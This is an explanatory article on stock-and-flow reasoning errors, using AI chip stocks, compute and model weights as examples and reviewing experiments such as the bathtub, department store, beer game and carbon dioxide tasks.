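# Stock and flow reasoning errors in AI policy: compute, model weights and diffusion

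## Stocks, flows and delays in AI

Stock and flow reasoning errors are mistakes about how an accumulated amount relates to the rates at which it grows and shrinks. A stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of AI chips (specialised processors that train and run AI models) in a country. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains, such as the number of chips the country buys each year. Suppose the country has a million chips and buys 400,000 one year and, after a new rule halves sales, 200,000 the next. Its stock would still grow in the second year unless it scrapped at least 200,000 chips that year.

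The distinction between stocks and flows matters in AI policy because governments mostly act on flows, such as this year's chip exports or the next model release, while the outcomes they care about often depend on stocks, such as the chips and models somebody already has.

### The accumulation rule

An inflow adds to a stock, an outflow takes away from it, and the net flow is the inflow minus the outflow. Nothing else can change a stock, a point on which Sterman (2009), in *Stocks and Flows*, a textbook chapter from the MIT management school, is strict: more staff at a service desk do not shorten the queue directly, they raise the rate at which customers leave it. In yearly steps the rule is

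S(t) = S(0) + the sum, over years 1 to t, of (inflow − outflow)

where S(0) is the stock at the start and S(t) the stock after t years. With ever shorter steps the sum becomes an integral, and the net flow is the stock's rate of change.

A stock rises when inflow exceeds outflow, falls when outflow exceeds inflow, and stays constant when the two are equal. Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017) remark in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure* that this rule looks almost too simple to study, though most of the people they tested could not apply it to a graph.

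Here is the example again, in thousands of chips, assuming that a tenth of the chips in use at the start of each year fail or are scrapped that year.

| Year | Chips at start | Inflow (bought) | Outflow (retired) | Net flow | Chips at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | +300 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 200 | 130 | +70 | 1,370 |
| 3 | 1,370 | 200 | 137 | +63 | 1,433 |
| 4 | 1,433 | 200 | 143 | +57 | 1,490 |

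In year 2, purchases fall by half and the net flow falls by more than three quarters, yet the stock grows by 5%. After that, the net flow shrinks every year, but the stock keeps rising because the net flow stays above zero.

### Telling a stock from a flow

Units usually show whether a quantity is a stock or a flow. A stock of chips is measured in chips, and the matching flow is measured in chips per year. The choice of period is arbitrary (200,000 a year is the same rate as 50,000 a quarter), but a flow must have one. Sterman adds a second test, which is to imagine a photograph of the scene. Anything one could count in the photograph is a stock. One could count the chips in a warehouse this way, but not tell how fast the warehouse was filling.

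Computing power is harder to classify because its unit already includes "per second". Engineers rate a chip by the arithmetic operations it can perform each second, written FLOP/s. Installed compute, the total computing power of the chips in use at a given time, is still a stock, because it changes only when someone adds or retires chips. The flow that changes it is measured in FLOP/s per year. Sterman gives a similar example from business, a manager's belief about incoming orders, which is a stock even though its unit is widgets per week. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, avoids the "per second" by counting in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

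The number of operations those chips perform over a year is yet another quantity. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. A thousand of them running for two months at 30% of peak perform on the order of 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives this as the scale of the training run behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. If the same thousand chips run for a year, they perform six times as many operations, though installed compute has not changed. A freeze on the number of chips therefore does not limit the total operations their owner can eventually perform.

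### Retirement and the equilibrium level

The table assumes a retirement rate of 10%, meaning that a tenth of the stock leaves use each year. A constant rate makes the outflow grow with the stock, so with steady purchases the stock heads for the level at which retirements equal purchases:

equilibrium stock = inflow ÷ retirement rate

If 200,000 chips are added each year and 10% of the stock retires each year, the stock levels off at two million chips. A 10% retirement rate implies an average life of ten years, so multiplying 200,000 by ten gives the same answer. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) lists this relation as Little's law.

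Cutting purchases from 400,000 to 200,000 chips a year lowered the country's equilibrium stock from four million to two million. The country had only 1.3 million chips at the time, so its stock kept growing, but toward the lower equilibrium. The stock would have shrunk only if purchases had fallen below 130,000 a year, the number of chips being retired. The gap between the stock and its equilibrium shrinks by a tenth each year, so it takes about six and a half years to halve. If purchases stopped altogether, half the chips would still be in use after that time.

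Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. Hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is disputed, and sales have grown so quickly that most AI chips in the world are recent, so retirements are small relative to the total. The effect of sales growth lasts only while that growth continues. In a country whose purchases had stopped growing, the retirement rate would matter a good deal.

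How fast the stock of chips drains also depends on which chips are counted. The stock of chips good enough for frontier training drains faster than the stock of chips that still run. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that, for designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, and that chips stay in wide use for other work after that.

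Some stocks hardly drain. The United States banned lead paint in 1978, but Sterman notes that the lead was still in the walls of inner-city housing decades later, because only costly removal or demolition takes it out.

### Fixed and gradual delays

A delay is the time between an action and its effect on the quantity of interest. Every delay contains a stock of whatever has gone in and not yet come out. For chips, this stock is the supply line, which consists of chips that a buyer has ordered or a factory has started but that have not yet arrived.

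With a fixed delay, or pipeline delay, everything arrives after the same interval, while with a gradual delay the arrivals spread out. *Generic Structures* (Albin, 1998) describes the simplest gradual case, in which the outflow at any moment equals the stock in transit divided by the average delay. The same formula applies to chips retired at a constant rate, with a chip's working life as the delay.

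The table shows how many chips from an order of 120,000 have been delivered by each date if the average delay is 12 months. It compares a fixed delay, a gradual delay with one stage, and a gradual delay with three stages of four months each (such as manufacture, packaging and shipping).

| Months after the order | Fixed | Gradual, one stage | Gradual, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 34,000 | 10,000 |
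| 12 | 120,000 | 76,000 | 69,000 |
| 24 | 120,000 | 104,000 | 113,000 |

The average delay is a year in every column, but the share of the order delivered early on differs. With one stage, deliveries are fastest immediately after the order and then tail off. With three, deliveries start near zero, build to a peak and then fall, because each stage delays the output of the one before it. Albin shows that adding stages moves the peak later and closer to the average delay, and that a fixed delay is the limiting case of infinitely many stages. Someone who checked after four months could find anything from none of the order to a quarter of it delivered, even though the average delay is the same.

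### The chain from equipment to copies

AI hardware and models form a chain of such stocks: chipmaking equipment, chips made per year, installed compute, training runs, trained models, and copies of those models held by others.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography tools, the most complex machines in chipmaking, which print the finest features on a chip. Nearly all leading AI chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan. Chipmaking equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, by Epoch AI's estimate, and about two years in total to reach high output, including installation and fine-tuning. A new plant takes four to five years.

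The equipment sets the flow of chips made per year, and that flow passes through its own buffers. In estimating chip components, Epoch AI assumes that a chip's silicon wafer is finished about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of unfinished goods and another $8.8 billion of finished goods for January 2026. A stoppage upstream would not fully affect sales until stocks like these had run down.

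Chips then have to become installed compute. Assemblers build them into servers and racks, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes, and the racks need a building with power and cooling. A data center usually takes one to two years to build, though the AI company xAI finished its Colossus site in 122 days. Epoch AI assumes by default that a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

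Developers divide the operations their installed compute performs among research, training and inference (running finished models for users). A company can therefore train a bigger model without adding hardware by giving training a larger share. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that leading companies could keep up their pace this way for another year or two if hardware growth slowed.

A completed training run adds a model to the stock of trained models. The model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run, alter and copy it. Publishing or stealing the weights adds to the stock of copies held by others.

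At some links in this chain, items move from one stock to the next, as when a chip leaves a warehouse for a data center. Other links don't use up the earlier stock. A lithography machine is still there after it makes a chip, and a developer still has its model after someone else copies it. At these links, the earlier stock sets the rate at which the later one grows, so the later stock keeps growing even when nothing more is added to the earlier one.

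Suppose a country has a million chips and factories that make 200,000 a year, and that new equipment would have raised annual output by another 50,000 each year. A ban then stops all new equipment. For simplicity, nothing retires and the existing machines keep working at the same pace. The table compares the country with and without the ban. Its last column shows the total computing done since the ban began, measured in chip-years (one chip running for one year).

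| Year of the ban | Shortfall in chips made that year | Shortfall in installed chips | Shortfall in total computing done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 43% | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 22% | 12% |

By the fourth year the ban has halved chip production, but the country has still done 88% of the computing it would have done without the ban. The effect is weaker and later in each successive column because each column accumulates the one to its left. Someone evaluating the ban after one year would therefore find almost no effect in the last column, but would be wrong to conclude that none was coming.

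The example also overstates how quickly the ban works, because it leaves out the supply lines. If machines already on order still arrive, output keeps rising for a year or more after the ban. A machine ordered today takes two years to reach full output, another ten weeks pass before a chip is sold, and fitting out a data center takes five months, so its first chips can join a training run only after about two and a half years. A rule on chip sales or access to weights acts further down the chain, with fewer stocks between it and its result.

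### Feedback and system dynamics

A feedback loop exists when a stock influences the flows that fill or drain it. For example, income from the chips a company already runs can pay for more chips. This is a reinforcing loop, which speeds up growth. A balancing loop, such as retirement in the examples above, pulls a stock toward some level.

System dynamics uses computer simulation to study such structures, and its models consist of stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops. Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had worked on feedback controls for machinery and on early digital computers, founded the field in the mid-1950s. MIT News' *Professor Emeritus Jay Forrester, digital computing and system dynamics pioneer, dies* traces its origin to a General Electric appliance factory that kept swinging between boom and bust. Forrester simulated how the factory's weekly orders, inventory, production rate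 and number of employees affected one another. He found that the company's own management practices, rather than market forces, caused the swings. He published a book on the method, *Industrial Dynamics*, in 1961.

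## Experiments on how people judge accumulation

In experiments, many educated adults misjudge how a stock will change when they are shown its inflow and outflow. Researchers call this stock-flow failure. The tasks have one stock, one inflow and one outflow, with no delays or feedback, and require no calculation.

### The bathtub task

In the original study, *Bathtub dynamics* (2000), Sweeney and Sterman showed MIT graduate students a picture of a bathtub, with graphs of the water flowing in and draining out, and asked them to sketch the amount of water in the tub over time. Another version used a company's receipts and expenditures and asked for its cash balance.

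Cronin and Gonzalez report in *Understanding the Building Blocks of Dynamic Systems* that only 36% of the students answered the bathtub task correctly. But the pattern of the flows made a large difference. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman cites an average of 83% for the MIT students on the simplest bathtub graph.

### The department store task

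A second task, which Sterman introduced in 2002, needs no drawing. A graph with two lines shows how many people enter and leave a department store in each minute of a half-hour period. Participants answer four questions:

1. During which minute did the most people enter the store?
2. During which minute did the most people leave?
3. During which minute were the most people in the store?
4. During which minute were the fewest people in the store?

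They can also tick a box marked "can't be determined". The first two questions are about flows, and anyone who can read the graph can answer them. The last two are about the stock.

In Sterman's first group of MIT students, 94% answered the flow questions correctly and 42% the stock questions. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman gave the task to another 173 graduate students, mostly from MIT, in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2008). All of them had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The two flow questions were answered correctly by 96% and 95% of the students, and the two stock questions by 44% and 31%. Answers within a minute of the correct one counted as right.

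The lines cross at minute 13. The store fills until then because more people enter than leave, and empties afterwards as more leave than enter, so it is fullest at minute 13 and emptiest at either the start or the end. The area between the lines before the crossing is the number of people gained, and the area after it is the number lost. The second area is twice as large, so the store is emptiest at minute 30. The researchers asked 12 members of MIT's support staff which area was bigger, and all 12 chose correctly.

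The same study used a shorter version with simpler numbers, shown below. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net flow | People in store, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
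| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

Arrivals peak in minute 4 and exceed departures by the most in minute 2. The store is fullest in minutes 6 and 7, when the only notable feature of the flows is that they have become equal.

### The correlation heuristic

The wrong answers to the original task follow a pattern. Here is how the 173 graduate students answered the two stock questions.

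| Answer | When was the store fullest? | When was it emptiest? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (minute 13; minute 30) | 44% | 31% |
| Widest gap between the lines (minute 8; minute 17) | 29% | 29% |
| Highest point of one line (minute 4; minute 21) | 3% | 2% |
| Can't be determined | 17% | 25% |
| Other or no answer | 7% | 13% |

At minute 8 the store is filling faster than at any other time. Many students said the store was fullest then, although more people would enter than leave for another five minutes. Cronin and colleagues attribute such answers to a correlation heuristic, the mistaken assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its inflow or net flow. Few students chose the minute when arrivals peaked. Most of those who used the heuristic accounted for departures but treated the difference between the flows as the number of people in the store.

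Cronin and Gonzalez explain this mistake a little differently. They think people do calculate the stock, but as inflow minus outflow, leaving out the people already in the store. Both explanations predict the answer "minute 8", so researchers cannot use the four questions to distinguish between them.

Neither account explains why some students answered "can't be determined". The graph does not show how many people were in the store at the start, so nobody can work out the number inside at any later minute. Some of them may have noticed this but not realized that the timing of the peak does not depend on the starting number.

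The heuristic does give the right answer in one case, when the net flow is positive and grows exponentially. The stock then grows exponentially too, since the integral of e^(gt) is e^(gt)/g. Cronin and colleagues call this an accident, but many economic quantities grow in roughly this way, and the heuristic will look reliable for them until the growth changes. Their example is the US federal deficit and the national debt, which had a correlation of 0.80 from 1950 to 2005. Someone who had watched both rise might expect a smaller deficit to bring the debt down, but only a surplus can do that. Experiments on carbon dioxide have found the same confusion between emissions and the amount in the atmosphere.

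To test the heuristic directly, the researchers asked 282 MIT students to draw the number of people in the store. Each student saw one of eight pairs of flow lines, and a drawing counted as correct if it had the right general shape. Overall, 54% of students succeeded. The share ranged from 83% when both flows were constant to 19% when arrivals followed an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71% copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow exactly.

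Some of these errors are less serious than others. In one version, departures were constant while arrivals started at the same level and rose in a straight line. The correct drawing curves upward, because the store fills faster and faster. More than half the students got this wrong, and nearly all of those who did drew a straight rising line. They understood that the store was filling but missed that the rate of filling was increasing.

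Another version is closer to the previous section's example, in which a country halved its chip purchases and its stock of chips kept growing. Arrivals fell steadily but stayed above departures until the final minute, so the store kept filling, but more and more slowly. 44% of the students drew the wrong shape, but only a third of those, about 15% of the group or five people, drew the number of people falling. Almost half of the wrong drawings were straight rising lines. In the reverse case, where arrivals rose but stayed below departures, about 18% drew the store filling up when it was emptying. The MIT students got the direction of the stock wrong much less often than its shape.

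### Tests of other explanations

People might fail the department store task for reasons unrelated to accumulation. Cronin and colleagues tested several of these in four further experiments.

The researchers first tested the effects of mental load and graph reading. They cut the task from 30 minutes of data to 12 and gave 271 MIT students the numbers as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a paragraph of text.

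| Format of the 12-minute task | Fullest: correct | Emptiest: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph | 69% | 55% |
| Table | 54% | 45% |
| Text | 47% | 42% |

Participants did no better with the table or the text than with the graphs, which suggests that trouble reading graphs did not cause the failure. They did better with the bar graph than with the line graph, but the difference could be due to chance.

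The evidence on mental load is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper compares only the short line graph with the original one, and finds no significant difference. With all four formats pooled, the short task gave 56% and 46% correct, against 44% and 31% for the original. Sampling error alone would seldom produce a gap that large. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted an answer within a minute of the correct one as right. For the question of when the store is fullest, that allows three of the 12 minutes in the short task but only three of 30 in the original. The two groups also came from different years' classes. Fewer numbers may help a little, but about half the students still failed the short task.

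The second experiment tested whether an unfamiliar setting caused the errors. Each of 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University saw the original graph with one of three stories: people in a store, water in a bathtub, or the distance between two moving cars. Depending on the story, between 22% and 38% correctly said when the stock was highest, and the differences between stories were not significant. With only 13 to 18 people per story, however, the experiment could easily have missed a sizable effect.

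The third experiment tested motivation and carelessness, using 69 undergraduates at George Mason University. One group answered the questions once, with no reward. Students in the other group had to stay for an hour unless they got all four answers right sooner. An experimenter marked their answers right or wrong, without explaining why, and let them try again.

The chance to leave early did not improve students' first answers. In the group offered this chance, 16% correctly said when the store was fullest and 13% when it was emptiest, compared with 19% and 22% in the other group. With repeated feedback, the shares eventually rose to 81% and 84%. Students who are repeatedly told they are wrong can also find the answer by elimination, so these figures do not show that so many came to understand accumulation. The remaining students still had not found the answer by the end of the hour. Many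 participants expressed disbelief when told that an answer was wrong.

The fourth experiment tested whether people understand accumulation but do not think to use it. Before the main task, 37 George Mason undergraduates were asked about a store that ten people entered and five people left every minute. The store started empty, and the students had to write down how many people were in it in each of the first five minutes. The correct answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen of the 37 got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5.

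Some of the 18 may only have misunderstood the instruction, which could be read as asking how many people the store gained each minute. But their later answers suggest a deeper problem, since none of them could say when the store was fullest in a five-minute version of the department store task, while 53% of those who had passed the warm-up could.

The warm-up may have helped. In the whole group, 27% correctly identified when the store was fullest and 38% when it was emptiest, compared with 8% and 16% of similar students who had not done the warm-up. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The four experiments give good evidence that neither difficulty reading graphs nor low motivation is the main cause of the errors. They do less to rule out effects of setting, mental load and prompting.

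### Expertise

Doctors have to judge accumulation, for instance when they balance the fluids a patient receives and loses. *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure* (Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter, 2010) therefore compared 180 medical students with 180 undergraduates who had no medical education. Each participant saw the department store graph with one of six stories attached. The table gives the share who correctly said when the stock was highest.

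| Subject of the graph | Medical students | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| People in a store | 69% | 27% |
| Body weight | 47% | 30% |
| Body fluids | 33% | 3% |
| Bone tissue | 14% | 13% |
| Body temperature | 7% | 3% |
| Blood glucose | 6% | 0% |

Overall, 29% of the medical students and 13% of the undergraduates were right. On the question of when the stock was lowest, 23% and 14% were right. But the medical students did best on the one nonmedical problem, and were no better than the undergraduates on three of the four medical problems. Those with more years of medical education did no better than those with fewer. The medical students' lead therefore looks more like a result of general ability, or of how the two groups took the test, than of medical knowledge. The medical students answered an online survey, while the undergraduates filled in a paper form in return for a candy bar.

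These were also students with an average of a year and a half of medical education, so the study says little about experienced doctors.

The differences between the rows are as important as those between the columns. With the same graph, the medical students' success rate ranged from 6% to 69% depending on the story. So the setting does matter, contrary to the small Carnegie Mellon experiment, although a familiar setting does not reliably help. Some of the medical stories may have been misleading. The glucose problem presented the production of two hormones, glucagon and insulin, as the inflow and outflow of blood glucose. Hormones change the rates at which glucose enters and leaves the blood but are not themselves flows of glucose, so students who knew this had good reason to hesitate.

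### Training

Teaching people about stocks and flows has better support. Sterman studied an introductory system dynamics course at MIT that spent two 80-minute sessions, some reading and one assignment on stocks and flows. On the first day, 255 students took the department store task. They scored 95% and 93% on the flow questions and 51% and 38% on the stock questions, much like earlier classes.

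In the ninth session, 167 of the students took the drawing task with the eight pairs of flow lines. Sterman switched tasks to keep students from relying on their memory of the first one, so there are no before-and-after scores on the same test. He compared their results with those of the previous year's class, who had done the drawing task on their first day.

| Flow pattern in the drawing task | Wrong, untaught class | Wrong, after the course |
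|---|---|---|
| Constant net flow | 21% | 15% |
| Flows that change in a straight line | 46% | 15% |
| Flows that change along a curve | 64% | 41% |
| All patterns | 46% | 25% |

The share of all students who copied the shape of a flow also fell, from 33% to 13%. Students were not randomly assigned to the two classes, but their backgrounds were very similar, and the same instructor gave them the task under the same conditions, so the course probably caused most of the improvement.

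Students who had done well on the department store questions were no more likely than the others to succeed at the drawing task. Sterman takes this as a sign that the course helped students who had not understood accumulation before. It may also mean that the two tasks measure partly different skills. It is also unclear how well the students would recognize a stock outside a course about stocks, or how long the benefit lasted.

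Earlier studies of training had produced mixed results. Sterman describes a 2005 study by Pala and Vennix in which students who took a system dynamics course improved more on the department store task than students in a research methods course. But on a manufacturing task, one group did worse after its course than before, and on a climate task, performance did not change significantly. In a study by Kainz and Ossimitz, average scores on the simplest bathtub task rose from 36% to 54% after a 90-minute lesson. Only 64 of the 94 students took the second test, and those who left may have been the weaker students.

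A short exercise may help if it draws attention to the right feature of a problem. Gonzalez and Wong (2011), in *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, had 63 people compare two accumulation problems, one about a bank account and one about a water tank, before they attempted the department store task. For some, the stock in the practice problems rose and then fell, as it does in the store, while for others it followed a different path. In the first group, 66% correctly identified when the store was fullest and 72% when it was emptiest, compared with 42% and 39% in the second group.

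A follow-up with 83 people, which used two different problems for comparison, did not reproduce the overall difference. People who practised on problems whose stock rose and fell got 64% correct on both questions, and the others got 61% and 56%. The benefit was still large among the 25 people who had drawn a practice stock incorrectly, but that is a small group to rely on.

### The dispute over task format

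Cronin and colleagues conclude that stock-flow failure is a basic reasoning error, comparable to the mistakes people make with probability. Other researchers think much of it comes from how the tasks are presented.

Cronin and Gonzalez had made an early version of this argument after finding that other changes to the task had little effect. In their first experiment, with 81 students, results were no different when the graph showed a checking account instead of a store. Telling students that researchers would inspect their answers and compare their university with others didn't help either. In a second experiment, they replaced the original graph with two parallel lines, over either five or 21 minutes. The shorter version was no easier, even though second-grade arithmetic was enough to solve it.

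The type of wrong answer did change. "Can't be determined" rose from about 11% of responses to the stock questions with the original graph to 56% with parallel lines. Parallel lines are the same distance apart everywhere, so there is no widest gap to choose. A third experiment, with 36 students, used the original graph again. Of the 30 who were wrong about when the store was fullest, 25 chose the widest gap. Cronin and Gonzalez concluded that the graph leads people to look at its most striking points and overlook what has built up.

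Later think-aloud studies fit this description. Gonzalez and colleagues cite one from 2014 in which most participants focused on the peaks of the lines and the difference between them. In *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure*, Aşık and Doğança Küçük (2021) recorded 40 Turkish undergraduates in mathematics education as they worked on the department store and bathtub tasks. The students had trouble at every stage, from reading the problem to planning and monitoring their work, and were least effective at checking their answers.

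The wording of the questions may add to the difficulty. Jensen (2005), in *Balancing Bathtubs in Math Class*, split the bathtub task and a similar one into parts for first-semester engineering students and found that many of them had misunderstood some of the questions. The usual stock questions ask for a single minute, which may lead people to look for a single point on the graph. When Fischer and Gonzalez (2016) asked about the overall trend instead, fewer people failed. People also did better after an exercise that made them attend to a whole picture rather than its details.

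A related idea is that people answer too quickly and intuitively. *Does analytical thinking improve understanding of accumulation?* (Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan, 2015) tested this online with 400 people. Those who first did a task designed to encourage analytical thinking gave more correct answers. This does not necessarily contradict the George Mason experiment, where rewarding correct answers made no difference. A reward gives people a reason to be careful with the method they are already using, but they may never suspect that the method is wrong.

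The main reply to the format argument is that students who saw the numbers in a table or in text did no better than those who saw a graph. Their errors were different, however. Among students who were wrong about when the store was fullest, 44% of those who saw a line graph chose the moment of greatest net inflow, compared with 16% for a bar graph, 3% for a table and 6% for text. Many of the others said the answer could not be determined. The line graph thus seems to encourage the correlation heuristic without causing the failure, and the heuristic explains few of the wrong answers about the peak when the numbers are in a table or text.

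Gonzalez and colleagues then tested 957 people online to see whether the graph's features affected their answers. They drew 18 versions, varying where the lines crossed, which area was larger and by how much. People first judged which area was larger, and were right about 98% of the time. Each then answered the four questions about one version. Only 18% could say when the store was fullest and 13% when it was emptiest. Neither the version they saw nor how accurately they had judged the areas made a difference. Most people could therefore compare the areas but did not know how to use them to work out when the store was fullest or emptiest.

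This result is strong evidence against poor graph design as the cause. It does not show whether wording matters, because all 18 versions asked the usual questions about a single minute. A question about the overall trend may remove a source of confusion, or it may give away part of the solution by telling people where to look. Gonzalez and colleagues consider the effect of question format unresolved. Either way, people who fail the standard task can often do better with a different prompt, so their failure is not a fixed inability to understand accumulation.

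## Experiments on delayed effects, and whether they carry over to AI policy

The department store task has no delays. In most real systems, an action takes time to change the stock, and this delay can lead people to make a different mistake.

People who misjudge a total get the stock wrong even though they can see the flows, as when someone thinks a country's stock of chips must have shrunk because its purchases halved. Misjudging a delay is an error about timing, and it can happen even when the stock is known. A buyer who knows exactly how many chips are in the warehouse, but has received none of those ordered six months ago, may conclude that the order was too small and order more.

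### The beer game

The best-known experiment on delays is a board game about a beer supply chain. MIT had used the game in teaching for nearly three decades when *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed it as an experiment. *Management Science* published the study in 1989.

Each team has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player ships beer to the customer or player below and decides how much to order from the player above (the factory decides how much to brew). Beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in storage costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case owed but not yet delivered costs $1. Each player bets $1, and the team with the lowest total cost takes the pot. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

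Customer demand changes just once. It is four cases a week at the start and eight cases a week from week 5 onward.

Sterman had records of 48 games but kept only the 11 without serious bookkeeping errors, which left 44 players, a mix of MIT students and business executives. The discarded games tended to have slightly higher costs, so the remaining players were probably a little better than average.

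The average team's costs were ten times the benchmark, the lowest cost that a simple ordering rule achieved in simulation. The comparison is somewhat harsh because, although the rule used only information the players had, Sterman chose its settings by simulating the same game, which no player could do. Still, even if a fair benchmark were several times higher, the average team's costs would exceed it.

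The teams' results also followed the same pattern. Players ran out of beer and built up unfilled orders, which peaked at an average of 35 cases between weeks 20 and 25. Then too much beer arrived, and inventories peaked at an average of 40 cases about five weeks later. The swings grew along the chain from customer to factory. Customers raised their orders by four cases a week, while the factories' orders rose by an average of 28 before collapsing.

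After the game, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a steep rise, to between 12 and 40 cases a week, followed by a fall. Many were shocked to see that demand had been flat since week 5. They had blamed customers for swings they had caused themselves, and many thought better forecasts of demand would have solved the problem. Uncertainty about demand cannot fully explain the swings, because they also occurred in a later version of the game in which all players were told how likely each level of demand was.

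### How ignoring the supply line leads to a glut

Sterman found that a simple rule described most players' orders well:

orders = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

Here α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the share of undelivered orders that the player takes into account. β ranges from 0, for a player who ignores each order until it arrives, to 1, for a player who counts everything on order. Orders cannot fall below zero.

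On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in a player's orders. The best value of β in simulation was 1, but the players' average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 took more than two-thirds of the supply line into account. Sterman inferred these values from what people ordered, so a low β could mean that a player forgot about earlier orders, or remembered them but did not trust the supplier to deliver.

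Suppose a laboratory has no chips and wants 6,400. Chips arrive three quarters after it orders them, and each quarter it orders half of what it thinks it still lacks. The table shows what happens if the laboratory ignores its supply line (β = 0) and if it counts all of it (β = 1).

| Quarter | Order if β = 0 | Chips held if β = 0 | Order if β = 1 | Chips held if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
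| 2 | 3,200 | 0 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 400 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 0 | 6,400 | 200 | 4,800 |
| 6 | 0 | 9,600 | 100 | 5,600 |
| 7 | 0 | 11,200 | 50 | 6,000 |

In quarter 2 the laboratory that ignores its supply line still has no chips. The gap looks as large as before, so it places the same order again in quarters 2 and 3. By quarter 5 it has the number it wanted and stops ordering, but another 4,800 chips are already on their way, so it ends up with 75% too many. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first one has not come yet.

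One of the factories in the experiment behaved almost exactly like this. Its estimated β was zero, and it ordered about two-thirds of its shortfall three weeks in a row before any of the new beer arrived. Its distributor's orders had risen from four cases a week to 20, and the factory's orders reached 50. Its inventory later peaked at 69 cases. By the end of the game the distributor was ordering only about five cases a week, so the factory had nearly 14 weeks' worth of beer in stock.

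A factory on another team faced a bigger surge, with its distributor ordering up to 50 cases, but the player running it took full account of what was already on order. The factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's. Both factories had the same delays, so the difference came from how the two players ordered.

### Understanding a stock and managing one

If people manage stocks badly because they do not understand accumulation, those who do well on the bathtub and department store tasks should also do well in games like this one. Researchers had often assumed this. In *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, Strohhecker tested the assumption with 79 business students in Germany.

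The students first played a computer game in which they ran production at a factory for pump parts. In each of 26 simulated weeks, they decided how many parts to start making, and the parts took three weeks to make. Late deliveries drove customers away. Afterwards the students took a paper test with five accumulation tasks, on which they averaged 49%. Their pay depended on both results.

Many of the students managed the factory worse than a mechanical rule would have. Of the 72 with usable results, 33 had higher costs than if they had made exactly as many parts as customers ordered each week, and 27 would have done better by starting 1,000 parts a week for the first 22 weeks, whatever happened.

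Students who understood accumulation better tended to have lower costs, but their test scores explained only about 10% of the differences in cost (a correlation of −0.31). When Strohhecker also controlled for general intelligence and grades in business and economics courses, for the 63 students with those records, the relationship was weak and no longer statistically significant.

Understanding accumulation may still help people manage a stock. The sample was small, and students who did well on the accumulation test also tended to score higher on the other two measures, which makes the effects hard to separate. If intelligence helps partly because intelligent people grasp accumulation more easily, then adjusting for intelligence removes some of the real effect of understanding accumulation. But even the unadjusted relationship is modest, so a person's answer to a bathtub problem is a weak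 predictor of how well they would run a system with delays.

### The carbon dioxide task

Research on climate change has gone furthest in linking stock-flow failure to policy. *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) starts from a contradiction in surveys, where most Americans thought climate change posed serious risks but also thought large cuts in emissions could wait.

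In one experiment, 212 MIT graduate students read a scenario in which atmospheric carbon dioxide rises gradually and then levels off by 2100. They had to work out how emissions and absorption (the carbon dioxide that oceans and plants take up) would change in that scenario. They learned that emissions were about twice absorption. For atmospheric carbon dioxide to level off, emissions must therefore fall until the two are equal.

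In this group, 84% gave answers that broke mass balance, the rule that whatever flows in and does not flow out must still be there. These answers showed the amount in the atmosphere levelling off while emissions stayed above absorption. A typical wrong answer has emissions rising and then levelling off along with the amount in the atmosphere, as the correlation heuristic predicts.

*Knowing how and knowing when* (Sterner, Adawi and colleagues, 2019) gave participants figures that show the size of the mistake. About 36 billion tons are emitted each year and 18 billion are absorbed. If emissions stopped growing and absorption stayed the same, the atmosphere would still gain 18 billion tons every year. Emissions would have to halve just to stop the increase, and then keep falling, because absorption declines as emissions do.

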